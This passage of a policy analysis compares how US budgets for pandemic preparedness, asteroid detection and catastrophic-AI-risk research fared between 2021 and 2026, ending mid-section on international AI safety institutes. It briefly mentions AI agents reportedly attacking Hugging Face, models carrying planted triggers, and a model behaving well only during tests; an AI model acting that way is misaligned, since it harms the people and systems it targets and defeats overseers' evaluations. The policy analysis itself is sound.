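Critics argue that the companies selling countermeasures gained too much influence over what the government bought. Their main example is Emergent BioSolutions, which made the only anthrax vaccine licensed in the United States. HHS used BioShield to buy 28.75 million doses for $700 million under contracts signed between 2005 and 2012. BioShield was supposed to lead to new products, but the FDA had already approved this vaccine.

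The company's share of BioShield grew in 2014 when it bought Cangene, which had received another $700 million for anthrax and botulism treatments. The two firms' products account for about 42% of what HHS spent from the ten-year fund.

The stockpile was also buying the vaccine. The New York Times reported in March 2021 that these purchases had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget for most of the previous decade. Meanwhile, the government had never fully replaced the masks it handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic, and hospitals ran short of masks when COVID-19 arrived.

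Suppliers also lobby for the budgets that pay them. Emergent BioSolutions (2023) called for "a comprehensive, unified biodefense budget" and cited a forecast of a 47–57% chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 over the next 25 years. In *Congress Must Prioritize Pandemic Preparedness in 2024 Funding*, the Alliance for Biosecurity, which represents suppliers, asked for more money for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile, and for an advisory committee to the agencies that plan countermeasures. It based its requests partly on those agencies' estimate of what they needed.

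The defence is that the government had nobody else to buy from. VaxGen, the most advanced competitor, had failed, and a factory with one customer may close if that customer skips a few years. Buying steadily kept the only source of the vaccine open. A new supplier would have needed years to win approval and might also have failed, as VaxGen did.

Both sides have a point, but the purchases are better evidence that the government and the only manufacturer needed each other than that the manufacturer had captured the government. To show capture, critics would have to show that HHS bought more than the threat justified, which is hard because much of the threat assessment is classified. Still, even a reasonable decision to protect one factory can leave too little money for masks if nobody compares the two uses.

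ASPR's latest figures suggest that Emergent doesn't automatically get the government spending it wants. In 2024 the agency estimated that the stockpile would need about $1.1 billion for anthrax products over five years. In its 2026 estimate, the agency allows $30 million a year for Emergent's newer anthrax vaccine, Cyfendus, because earlier estimates didn't match past appropriations and manufacturing levels.

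Congress still seems to fund products more readily than services. The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) describes a $105 million increase for developing and buying countermeasures. R&D World reports that the same bill cuts $237 million from the hospital programme, more than three-quarters of its 2025 funding. Hospitals also lobby, but a training and planning grant matters less to a hospital's finances than a stockpile contract does to a company with few other customers.

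### How large is the gap?

The $79.5 billion estimate for 2023 to 2027 comes from ASPR's March 2024 document. ASPR's web page for the same budget, *2023-2027 PHEMCE Multiyear Budget*, gives lower figures. The law requires a new estimate every year, but the next one didn't appear until July 2026.

| Estimate | Years covered | Stated need | Available at flat funding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 document | 2023–2027 | $79.5 billion | $33.1 billion | $46.4 billion |
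| ASPR's web page | 2023–2027 | $71.1 billion | $33.2 billion | $37.9 billion |
| July 2026 document | 2025–2029 | $66.9 billion | $33.4 billion | $33.5 billion |

The gap shrank because the agencies lowered their stated needs; the money available hardly differs between the three estimates. Nearly all of the difference between the first two estimates comes from the NIH, whose stated need beyond flat funding was $8.5 billion in the 2024 document and $442 million on the web page.

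The 2026 estimate is lower partly because ASPR scaled back its plans for a smallpox vaccine, two Ebola treatments and Cyfendus. The agency said its earlier figures for fully stocking such products did not match past appropriations. The new estimate is more realistic but less useful as a measure of need, because it will understate the need for any drug the country has always bought too little of.

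BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the latest gap. Its estimate rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027, and it is hard to see how any agency could sensibly spend nearly eight times as much from one year to the next. ASPR also says the estimate ignores competing priorities. The figure is best read as the cost of everything the agencies think is worth doing, which is far more than the minimum needed to avoid disaster. Even so, ASPR's warning about products that nobody will restock doesn't depend on the total.

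### The campaign for $30 billion

In March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Biden proposed spending $30 billion over four years to prepare for future pandemics as part of his $2.3 trillion American Jobs Plan. The money would have paid for vaccine research, faster production, training and a larger stockpile. Supporters later tried to include the money in a $3.5 trillion bill that Democrats planned to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority.

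Local health officials lobbied for the $30 billion, as did Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by Gabriel Bankman-Fried and funded largely by his brother Sam, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress found that 71% of voters, including 60% of Republicans, wanted Congress to provide the money.

By August, Democratic negotiators were considering only $5 billion, according to Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness*. They needed room for paid leave, care for the elderly and other programmes. Congress had also provided $10 billion for future outbreaks in a relief law that March, which may have made the new request seem less urgent.

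The journalist Eric Levitz, quoted by Common Dreams, argued that preparedness was easy to cut because the people it would save don't know it would save them, whereas the pensioners' organisation AARP would complain at once if Democrats dropped dental benefits for older people. This fits the research by Healy and Malhotra, in which voters rewarded relief but not prevention. It also shows that a favourable poll means little when few of those polled would change their vote over the issue.

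Republicans opposed the whole bill as too expensive. In December 2021 Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, said he couldn't support it either, citing inflation and the national debt. The Senate was evenly divided, so his decision ended the bill. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 left out the preparedness money. FTX collapsed that November, and the lobbying group lost its main source of funds.

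Even if Congress had approved the full sum, it would have lasted only four years. Senator Patty Murray's competing proposal came closer to sustained funding, with $4.5 billion a year for public health departments and other basic capacity.

### Later requests and the idea of an exemption

The White House tried again in its fiscal 2023 budget request. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Biden's 2023 Budget* puts the proposal at $82 billion over five years for HHS, of which ASPR expected $40 billion. The money would have been mandatory, outside the yearly spending bills, but Congress didn't approve it. Republicans were already resisting a much smaller request for COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, and wanted the administration to account for the relief money it already had.

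The following year, HHS asked for $20 billion over five years, about a quarter as much. By then Republicans controlled the House and were demanding spending cuts, and the debt-limit law of June 2023 took back pandemic money and added none. Mandatory funding is also at a disadvantage in Congress because it takes yearly control of the money away from the Appropriations Committees, and members of both parties on those committees have reason to keep it.

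Other supporters wanted to change the budget rules. Tom Frieden, who ran the CDC under President Obama, was among those who proposed a "Health Defense Operations" category for essential public health work. It would have been exempt from the legal caps on regular appropriations, under an arrangement modeled on the exemption for war spending. The proposal addressed a bias in the rules toward responding to outbreaks rather than preventing them. Congress can exempt emergency money from the caps after an outbreak begins, but money for prevention has to fit under them alongside other regular spending.

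Congress never created the category. Critics of the idea had a good argument in the war exemption, which Congress had used to pay for ordinary Pentagon costs. Every exemption weakens a cap, and supporters of other programmes would soon have asked for their own. The category also wouldn't have guaranteed any money, since Congress would still have had to vote for the funding each year.

### An international fund with no fixed income

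Fan and colleagues describe pandemic prevention as a global public good, because a country that stops an outbreak early also protects its neighbours. Poorer countries that spent only what was best for themselves would therefore spend less than is best for the world. The World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help close this gap. The fund uses money from governments and foundations to give low- and middle-income countries grants for disease tracking, laboratories and health workers.

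Countries apply to the fund in rounds, so they don't have to wait for an outbreak. This improves on emergency aid, which during COVID-19 was large but slow compared with the spread of the virus, according to Fan and colleagues. But the fund isn't supported by a tax or membership fee. In 2024 it sought another $2 billion, and by the end of October donors had pledged only about half. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international support.

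A grant can pay for a laboratory, but the country then has to pay its staff. The country can't be sure that the fund will have money for another grant, because the fund's donors have yearly budgets.

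## How the programmes fared when governments tried to cut them

In recent years, planetary defense and pandemic preparedness have both faced budget cuts, and also project cancellations, which can stop work even when the budget is left alone. Congress has resisted the budget cuts fairly well, at least for spacecraft and medical products, but it has done much less about the cancellations.

### The 2023 cut to NEO Surveyor

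The NEO Surveyor telescope faced its worst threat from the Biden administration, which had approved it. The project had planned to spend $170 million in fiscal 2023, but the administration requested $39.9 million, 76% less, and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. NASA wanted the money for other planetary missions.

According to *Increase Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a lobbying leaflet from the Alliance for Space Development, the project's funding trouble started in fiscal 2022, when Congress provided $142 million but NASA didn't let the project use most of it.

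Republicans on the House science committee, planetary scientists and space advocacy groups all defended the telescope. In its August 2022 authorization, Congress told NASA to be ready for launch by March 30, 2026, "or the earliest practicable date", which left NASA free to launch later. Congress then criticised the delay and appropriated at least $90 million for fiscal 2023, more than twice the request but about half of what the project had planned to spend.

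The telescope's funding soon recovered, reaching $255.7 million in fiscal 2024, more than the $210 million that the Alliance for Space Development had requested. But the project did not make up the lost time. NASA now plans to launch the telescope in September 2027, about a year and a half after the date in the authorization.

### Two attempts to halve NASA's science budget

The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 request would have cut NASA's science budget by 47% while sparing the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress cut science by only about 1% and gave the telescope more than the White House had requested.

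In the summer of 2025, a separate law gave NASA $10 billion over six years, mainly for human spaceflight, and about $3.1 billion of it counted towards fiscal 2026. Kiraly acknowledges that this money let Congress protect science without taking funds from NASA's other programmes.

The White House tried again for fiscal 2027, proposing a 46% cut to science. It said that more than 40 missions would end but named only a few. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) compares the proposal with earlier budgets line by line and counts 53 missions that had apparently lost their funding, not including NEO Surveyor. Dreier groups NEO Surveyor with two other spared missions, the Dragonfly probe to Saturn's moon Titan and the Roman space telescope, because all three were close to launch. Neither of the others looks for dangerous asteroids, so the White House may have spared NEO Surveyor mainly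 because it was nearly finished.

In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut to NASA's total budget but still cut $1.3 billion from science and favoured human spaceflight. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* lists at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor. That is 5% less than in 2026, which is unsurprising for a telescope nearing completion.

The Senate committee's November proposal was more generous. The Planetary Society reports that it rejected all 53 terminations and would give NASA $24.9 billion and raise science funding to $7.43 billion. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, justifies the NASA total mostly by competition with China and doesn't mention asteroids.

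### Planetary defense without the telescope

The rest of planetary defense was less secure. The OSIRIS-APEX spacecraft returned samples from an asteroid in 2023 and is now on its way to study Apophis, an asteroid that will pass close to Earth in 2029. The Planetary Society calls OSIRIS-APEX "an invaluable planetary defense mission", but the White House proposed cancelling it in its budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027. Congress provided $20 million for 2026, and House appropriators included the same amount for 2027.

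Planetary defense also relies on people and offices that have no budget line of their own. In May 2025 Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, told the House science committee that if the Ames Research Center in California could no longer assess impacts, NASA would lose its ability to give early expert advice to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which decides how large an area to protect. Committee members also worried about the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which early budget documents suggested might close.

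The proposed cuts did some damage before Congress voted. Kiraly reports that officials drew up plans to end 19 missions already in flight, and that more than 4,000 civil servants left under pressure. Dreier estimates that NASA lost a fifth of its staff in 2025. An appropriation in January could pay to replace the staff who had left, but could not bring them back.

### What 2024 YR4 and the lobbying contributed

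The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth peaked at about 3% in February 2025, three months before the House hearing. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* describes the scare as background to the hearing, where both parties took the asteroid threat seriously. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, spoke about the Chelyabinsk explosion, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked whether NASA should be spending more on asteroids.

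The scare over asteroid 2024 YR4 probably made the telescope a little harder to oppose, but there is no sign that it brought in much money. The telescope's 2026 request was only 4% above its 2024 funding. A year after the scare, the White House still tried to cut NASA science by nearly half. The asteroid was about 60 m across, too small to count towards the Brown Act's 140 m target.

The Planetary Society ran its largest lobbying campaign ever against the 2026 cuts, and Kiraly calls the result "a near-complete victory" for the society. The campaign's clearest claim to credit is for the rule that NASA must spend "no less than" a stated amount on each science division. Its supporters asked Congress for that wording, and the final law includes it. But House appropriators had put the rule in their own bill in July 2025, so the campaign may have helped to keep it rather than create it.

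The order of events in 2026 also suggests that Congress needed little persuading. Payload reported that 103 lawmakers from both parties had asked for $9 billion for NASA science the month before the White House published its request. The Planetary Society's campaign log, *Save NASA Science Action Hub*, shows that the Society and more than 20 other organisations sent a letter after House appropriators had proposed a flat NASA budget. The letter didn't change the House's 17% cut to science.

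The campaign may still have helped. Some of the 103 lawmakers may have signed because constituents had written to them the year before. But the Society's account isn't enough to separate the Society's effect from that of universities, aerospace firms and members of Congress who disliked the cuts anyway.

### The end of PREDICT

USAID, the American foreign aid agency, started PREDICT in 2009 to search wild animals for viruses that might infect people. The programme cost about $20 million a year, discovered more than 900 viruses and trained laboratory staff in about 30 countries. In September 2019, three months before China reported the first cases of COVID-19, USAID let the programme expire, which required no vote in Congress.

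USAID said PREDICT was ending as planned after ten years, and it intended to fund a successor. Dennis Carroll, who had run PREDICT, blamed officials who had become too cautious. In April 2020 the agency found about $2 million to extend the work for six months.

PREDICT might not have prevented the pandemic, though the timing of the cut looks terrible. It had collected viruses for ten years without identifying the one that caused COVID-19. In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued that there were far too many animal viruses to predict which would cause a pandemic, and that the money would do more good spent on watching for new infections in people. USAID started another virus-hunting project in 2021 and ended it early in 2023, after critics warned that collecting unknown viruses could itself start an outbreak.

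The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. Other American work on foreign outbreaks continues with fairly stable funding. For fiscal 2027, the House would keep the CDC's global health programmes at $693 million, according to KFF. The Senate committee would raise the State Department's global health funding by 3%, but the whole increase would go to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

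### How BARDA lost its mRNA projects

An mRNA vaccine gives the body instructions for making part of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise the virus. Developers can change the instructions quickly when a new virus appears, which is why these vaccines were among the first available against COVID-19.

In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna, mainly for vaccines against bird flu. In August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, claimed that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against respiratory infections and that mutations soon make them ineffective. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, because the COVID-19 vaccines continued to reduce severe illness and death even when they no longer prevented most infections.

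After the government cancelled Moderna's award, CEPI, the international vaccine coalition, promised up to $54 million in December 2025 for a late-stage trial of the company's bird flu vaccine. That was less than a tenth of the cancelled award.

BARDA kept its budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists $1 billion for it in the final fiscal 2026 law, which Congress passed after the cancellations. But protecting the agency's total didn't protect the vaccine technology that had worked fastest in the last pandemic. NASA's projects are harder to drop quietly because Congress names many of them and sets an amount for each. Even so, NASA held back NEO Surveyor's money in 2022.

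### A research institute with new priorities

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) also kept most of its money but lost pandemic research. In March 2025 its parent agency, the NIH, ended funding for nine centres that were developing drugs against families of viruses likely to cause pandemics, on the grounds that COVID-19 was over. In June it ended a network that studied emerging diseases abroad.

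Nature reported in January 2026 that NIAID was giving biodefense and pandemic preparedness lower priority and had told staff to remove both terms from its website. The institute's leaders wanted to focus on infections that already affect Americans, along with allergies and immune diseases.

NIAID's broad purpose had helped it keep its budget after the anthrax scare. That same breadth now let its leaders move money away from pandemics without asking Congress for a smaller budget.

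Meanwhile, Congress was defending the NIH as a whole. The White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by 40% for fiscal 2026. Senate appropriators instead voted 26 to 3 for a bill that added $400 million (Axios, 2025). Committees in both chambers have also rejected a cut of about $5 billion for fiscal 2027. These votes don't show how much NIAID would spend on pandemics.

### Hospitals lose and vaccine stocks gain

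The House committee's fiscal 2027 health bill would give the Hospital Preparedness Program $70 million, $237 million less than in 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Appropriations bill for FY 2027 advanced by House committee*. The programme had already lost most of its buying power since 2004, and the bill would cut its remaining funding by 77% in one year.

The same bill would increase funding for Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures, and for the Strategic National Stockpile. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports an overall cut of only $44 million to ASPR, the office that runs both of these and the hospital programme. So other parts of the office would gain about $193 million, most of what the hospitals would lose. The committee's majority said the increase for countermeasures would strengthen "America's biodefense".

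The case for favouring the stockpile over the hospital grants is that most hospitals, unlike some vaccine makers, could keep operating without the money. But someone has to distribute and administer the stockpile's drugs in an emergency, and the grants pay for some of the planning for that.

### The sums for 2023, 2026 and 2027

| Programme and fiscal year | White House request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
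|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor, 2023 | $39.9 million | – | – | At least $90 million |
| NEO Surveyor, 2026 | $266.3 million | $266.3 million | – | $300 million |
| NEO Surveyor, 2027 | Funded | At least $283.7 million | – | Not settled |
| OSIRIS-APEX, 2026 | Cancelled | – | – | $20 million |
| OSIRIS-APEX, 2027 | Cancelled | $20 million | Termination rejected | Not settled |
| All NASA science, 2026 | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.3 billion | $7.25 billion |
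| All NASA science, 2027 | $3.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.43 billion | Not settled |
| Hospital Preparedness Program, 2026 | – | – | – | $307 million |
| Hospital Preparedness Program, 2027 | – | $70 million | – | Not settled |
| Project BioShield, 2026 | – | – | – | $850 million |
| Project BioShield, 2027 | – | Above 2026 | – | Not settled |
| NIH, 2027 | $41.2 billion | $48.8 billion | $49 billion | Not settled |

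The NIH figures are not exactly comparable. Rock-Torcivia describes the House's $48.8 billion as money for biomedical research, about 97% of it for the NIH. The Senate's figure comes from WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*.

Congress had not settled fiscal 2027 spending by early December 2026. A stopgap running to December 11 kept agencies at about their 2026 rates, so the House's cut to hospital preparedness had not taken effect. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted another stopgap into the new year, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds expected it to last until February or March. Democrats had opposed the House's cut to NASA science, so their winning control of the next Congress improves its prospects.

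The White House budget office had also proposed rules that would give political appointees control over new federal grants and make existing ones easier to cancel. The Senate added a pause on these rules to the stopgap, and the House accepted it by 370 votes to 38. The pause was due to end with the stopgap. If the rules took effect, an administration could redirect research in both fields, as HHS did with mRNA vaccines, while still spending all the money Congress had provided.

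### Four explanations for who survived

People who study these budgets offer several reasons why some programmes survive, including low cost, a contractor with supporters in Congress, a legal target that anyone can check, and freedom from the political fight over COVID-19. The cases above allow a rough test of these four.

| Case | Approximate cost | Major contractor or laboratory | Countable legal target | Part of the COVID-19 dispute | Outcome |
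|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor, 2023 | $170 million planned | Yes | Yes | No | Cut, then partly restored |
| NEO Surveyor, 2026–27 | $300 million a year | Yes | Yes | No | Protected |
| OSIRIS-APEX | $20 million a year | Yes | No | No | Rescued by Congress |
| PREDICT | $20 million a year | No | No | No | Ended |
| BARDA's mRNA projects | Almost $500 million in total | Yes | No | Yes | Cancelled |
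| Hospital preparedness | $307 million a year | No | No | Slightly | Large cut proposed |
| Project BioShield | $850 million a year | Yes | No | Slightly | Increase proposed |

**Low cost** explains very little about how the programmes fared. NEO Surveyor and the hospital programme received almost the same amount in 2026, but the House committee would cut one by 5% and the other by 77%. BioShield costs nearly three times as much as either, yet its budget would grow. A small budget made OSIRIS-APEX cheap to rescue, but it also made PREDICT easy to drop with little public argument.

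**Local support for a contractor or laboratory** fits more of the cases. Supporters of NASA science think local benefits help persuade Congress. AAU's *Community NASA SMD FY27 Letter* tells Congress that the money supports economic activity in every state and most congressional districts. Hospital grants also reach every state, but few hospitals depend on them as much as a spacecraft team or a vaccine factory may depend on a single government programme.

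Local support didn't sway the White House, though. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California manages both NEO Surveyor and VERITAS, a planned mission to Venus. In 2026 the White House requested money for the first and tried to cancel the second. Congress kept both, which suggests that a laboratory's political supporters have more influence in Congress than in the White House budget office. HHS cancelled Moderna's award when the company's home state, Massachusetts, had no Republicans in Congress.

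A measurable legal target was not enough to protect NEO Surveyor in 2023. The administration cut the project even though the Brown Act's deadline had already passed. The target still gave the telescope's defenders a good argument, and the Alliance for Space Development put it at the top of its leaflet. But Congress also rescued OSIRIS-APEX and many other missions that have no such target, and House appropriators favoured BioShield, which has none either.

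**Partisan division after COVID-19** is the best explanation for the mRNA cancellations, since Kennedy was a leading critic of the COVID-19 vaccines. It poorly explains what happened to preparedness programmes in general. PREDICT ended before the pandemic, and House Republicans raised BioShield's funding in the same bill that cut hospital grants. Rock-Torcivia reports that they also added $184 million for the CDC's work on readiness and emerging threats, while cutting the agency's overall budget by $1 billion.

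Committee votes are a poor measure of this division. The House health bill passed by 34 votes to 28 along party lines, but the bill that funds NASA passed almost the same way, by 32 to 28. Democrats opposed the NASA bill mainly because of its provisions on the Commerce and Justice Departments.

The second explanation therefore fits the cases best, and partisan division accounts for its main exception. But there are only seven cases, two of them about the same telescope, and all involve contested programmes. The programmes with large contractors also make things that Congress can name and count, such as a spacecraft or a vaccine stockpile, while PREDICT and the hospital grants paid mostly for people and planning. These cases therefore can't show whether Congress was protecting the contractors or the products.

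## Public money for research on catastrophic AI risk in 2026

Government funding for work on catastrophic AI risk pays mostly for people, as PREDICT and the hospital grants did, and the United States funds very few of them. The main American body is CAISI, the center for testing AI models at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The law that provided this money also gave NASA thirty times as much for one asteroid telescope.

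Even the $10 million isn't all for research on catastrophes. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI also manages voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate other agencies.

### How CAISI gets its money

In the explanatory statement for the 2026 law, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement. The next part, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, lets NIST use "up to" $10 million of this to expand its work through CAISI. So Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI. The same law set minimums for NASA's science divisions.

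CAISI also has a one-time $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology. Transformer spreads the loan over two years in its estimate and puts CAISI's total for this year at about $15 million, a third of which comes from the loan.

NIST's total funding seems to have risen from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a letter by House members, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In 2025, the same group had organised a letter from two dozen companies, universities and advocacy groups asking for more NIST funding.

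But little of the increase went to NIST's own research. The agency's research account grew by $392 million, but a budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows that $405 million of that account was for outside projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for the laboratory programmes fell from $857 million to $844 million. Any estimate of what the lobbying achieved should therefore exclude those projects.

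### The White House asked for more

For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $28 million for CAISI, up from $11 million in 2026 by NIST's count, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, to $729 million. It had treated NEO Surveyor similarly a year earlier.

House appropriators allowed $725 million for the laboratory programmes, nearly the same as the request, so NIST could expand CAISI if it cut something else. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for all of NIST. A summary from the committee's Republicans mentions artificial intelligence but gives no amount for CAISI.

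An extra $17 million would come from a bill that the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts at $82.6 billion for 2026, so it would be about one dollar in every 4,900. But the White House wanted to cut the whole bill by 9%, and the science agencies it funds by 31%. Under a budget like that, even a small increase has to come from another programme with its own defenders.

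In mid-November, Senate committee chair Susan Collins had not said whether the committee would meet to debate its proposals, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Until Congress acts, the stopgap funds CAISI at roughly its 2026 rate.

### A bill to give CAISI a legal basis

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. No law established it, so a Commerce Secretary could close it without asking Congress to repeal one.

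H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would establish the office in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

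The committee also widened the bill's scope with two amendments, which added standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and research on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). The House Science Committee lists both amendments as passed by voice vote. They bring CAISI's work closer to research on loss of control, but the sum in the bill stayed the same.

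Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources instead cite a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Transformer is apparently wrong that the rule kept amendments from being offered, since the committee's record lists Obernolte's. But a ceiling would explain why the chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure yet worried about harming the bill's progress.

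The $100 million is an informed guess, because nobody has published a plan for CAISI comparable to that of NASA's 2003 team, which priced 28 ways of searching for asteroids before recommending one. The $20 million is $8 million less than the White House requested for 2027. If the bill passed unchanged, an appropriator who wanted to spend less could cite the $20 million as Congress's own view of what CAISI should cost.

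According to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, the section creating the center would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the center's legal basis would end about two months into fiscal 2032, the last year for which the bill authorizes money. The center's supporters would then face the same renewal problem as PAHPA's supporters.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The experts it needs can earn far more at AI companies, and he wanted enough money to bring them into government temporarily. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have voted for the $100 million.

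The day before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told Kratsios that this "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". By early December, CAISI's regular funding had not increased. The White House had made its request for $28 million months before the attack, so it wasn't a response to it.

The bill has made little progress. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills came out of a larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass them by early January, the sponsors must reintroduce them.

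The House Science Committee had already approved a similar bill in September 2024, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed it, but it never became law. The first version of the Brown Act also failed, so one failed bill doesn't mean a later one will fail.

The next Congress may be more willing to fund this research. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. One of its chairs is George Whitesides, who asked at the 2025 asteroid hearing whether NASA was spending enough. But much of the new political interest is in rules for companies, such as audits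 and incident reports, and Congress could pass those without funding any research.

### CAISI's budget survived, but its independence did not

CAISI kept its $10 million when Trump replaced Biden, unlike many science programmes, but it has since lost some of its freedom to work. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Neither step required a budget cut, and BARDA had likewise kept its budget while losing its mRNA projects.

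Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for AI safety research, so the outlet isn't neutral on whether CAISI deserves more money. But its account of the removal and the halted reports is specific enough to check.

A law would make CAISI harder to close, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a White House from choosing the center's director or withholding its reports unless Congress included protections against both.

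### The National Science Foundation and the military agencies

NSF has funded some of this research through universities. In 2023 it started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme worth $20 million over two rounds of grants, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. It was a rare case of a donor and a federal agency jointly funding an AI safety programme, but it was planned to make awards for only two years.

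Most AI research funded by NSF has no particular connection to catastrophic risk, and all of it depends on the agency's total budget. The White House asked to cut that budget by 54% for fiscal 2027. House appropriators proposed $7 billion, about a fifth less than in 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate committee proposed $8.8 billion.

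Researchers outside the companies also need computers. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for another of Obernolte's bills, which would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives academics access to computing power and data. The programme could support research on how a large model might deceive its users, but it also serves every other kind of AI research.

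The defence and intelligence research agencies have worked on related problems. DARPA's GARD programme looked for ways to protect AI from inputs designed to fool it, and TrojAI, at the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, looked for hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a model. Methods for finding these triggers might also help to find a model that behaves well only during tests. But both programmes aimed to make AI dependable for the government's own use, so counting their whole budgets as research on catastrophic risk would greatly inflate the total.

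### Britain spends more

The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. The institute has given its budget as £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound), compared with CAISI's $15 million. The UK figure is nearly nine times CAISI's regular funding of $10 million. Britain spends about $1.30 per resident each year on its institute, and the United States spends about 4 cents.

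The difference seems to show in the results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for some of their 2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, so this comparison covers only public findings.

The institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. A Conservative government created it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". British departments also have multi-year spending plans, which makes it easier to hire researchers than under an American stopgap funding bill.

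Some of the institute's money goes to outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The project started with £15 million from public bodies, companies and charities, and by February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore provided about a fifth of the money for research that might criticise its own products, which is tolerable as long as the institute decides who gets the grants.

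Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a separate £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Its original aim was to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system would stay within safe limits in a specified setting, such as running an electricity grid. ARIA has unusually strong legal protection, because the 2022 act that created it bars ministers from dissolving it by regulation for ten years. That protection does not cover individual programmes, so ARIA can change or end Safeguarded AI at any time.

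### The EU and Canada

The European Union has the firmest legal basis. Its AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission responsible for supervising the most capable general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. This duty has no expiry date, and removing it would take a new law. However, little EU money is clearly for safety research. In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help with risks including biological weapons and loss of control. The money is for assessments the regulator needs, which overlap with research but leave scientists little room to pursue their own questions.

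Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The institute is an office within a government department and has no statute of its own. No American programme can count on funding for as long as five years, but the institute will need new money around 2029.

### What donors and companies add

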